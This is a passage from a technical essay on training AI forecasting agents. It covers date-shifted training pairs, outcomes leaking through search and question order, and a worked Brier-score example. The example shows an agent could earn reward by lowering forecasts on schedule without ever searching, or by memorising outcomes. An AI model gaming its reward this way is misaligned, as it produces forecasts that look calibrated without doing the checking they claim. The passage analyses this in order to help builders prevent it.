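
The most direct way to teach a model that beliefs change with time would be to show it the same question on different dates. No published study appears to have trained a forecaster this way. The closest work is ChronoState and TicToc's preference training, which both vary elapsed time but teach actions instead of probabilities.

Each pair would have the same wording, evidence and instructions, and only the date would change. As in the date-shift test, the set needs some cases where the answer should stay the same:

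| Situation | Dates | Target answers |
|---|---|---|
| Signing by 31 December, constant hazard, treaty known to be unsigned | 1 January and 1 July | 30% and 16.3% |
| The same, but the agent has had no access to news | 1 January and 1 July | 30% and 30% |
| Governments have announced a ceremony for 31 December | 1 January and 1 July | 30% and 30% |
| Summit on 20 November, treaty known to be unsigned | 19 and 21 November | 25.6% and 0.8% |

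The second row matters because replayed questions rarely cover it. *Forecast-Dojo* always asks its questions at least two days before an event closes, so an agent trained there never has to consider that it may have missed the event. The agent could learn to treat every question as proof that the event hasn't happened yet, and then lower its forecasts even on a server where no report of the event could reach it.

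For real questions, the builder has to choose the training targets. Using the constant-hazard rule for all of them would teach the model that rule even where it is wrong. A better target, as in the date-shift test, is the probability implied by the model's own January forecasts for several deadlines, with the builder using real outcomes to correct the overall level.

The builder should hold some kinds of event and some hazard shapes out of the training pairs for testing. ChronoState's difficulty with quotas suggests that an agent trained on treaties may not handle court rulings. Testing only the stated date would also miss failures, because fine-tuning on shifted years changed the year models stated far more reliably than the year their verb tenses implied.

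### When the future leaks into training

An agent that has memorized the outcome has no incentive to learn how a forecast should fall as time passes. If it has memorized that the governments signed in October, it earns the most reward by answering close to 100% from January onwards.

Search engines can leak outcomes even when the agent limits results by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limiting results to January through September 2024. They found a page dated 14 January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, announced that October. The ranking of results can leak information too. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the pandemic.

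AlphaBet reduces these risks by searching a stored news archive instead of the live web. Its training forecasts also start in August 2025, after the model's release on 28 July. A release date is a safer boundary than a stated training cutoff, because models sometimes contain information about events after their cutoff.

The order of training questions can also leak answers. A model trained on a question about who won an election can then answer an earlier question about that party's primary from memory. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that it teaches the model to forecast only a short way ahead, since the model has just learned about everything up to that point. Ye and colleagues tested AlphaBet on events from March to May 2026, after its training period. Memorised outcomes therefore could not directly inflate its scores, but they could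 still have weakened what it learned.

### Lowering the forecast without looking for news

An agent can also earn part of the reward by lowering its forecasts on schedule and never searching. Suppose that on 1 July a search would reveal that one treaty in five has a final round of talks planned. Those treaties have a 60% chance of being signed and the others have a 5.4% chance, so the average is still 16.3%. On the single-answer scale, an agent that stays at 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.155. Lowering the forecast to 16.3% without searching improves the score to 0.137, and searching improves it to 0.089.

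Searching is therefore worth more than decay here, but the agent will learn this only if it searches often enough in training. A penalty of more than 0.048 for searching would make decay alone the better strategy. Measuring the reward as an improvement over the decayed forecast would not help under AlphaBet's method, because all 16 attempts at the same question and date would share a baseline, which cancels out.

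Training on ready-made evidence can make a model search less, even without a penalty for searching. Ye and colleagues retrained GLM-4.5-Air with an earlier method, OpenForecaster, which supplies fixed articles and no search tools. When the model was later given tools, it used them 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Its score improved on FutureX but worsened on Forecast-Dojo, where lower is better, from 0.731 to 0.765.

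To prevent this, a builder can add pairs with the same date but different available news. In a pair dated 1 July, one copy of the archive would contain a report of the final round and the other would not. An agent that gives 16.3% in both cases has learned the curve but not how to check whether it still applies.
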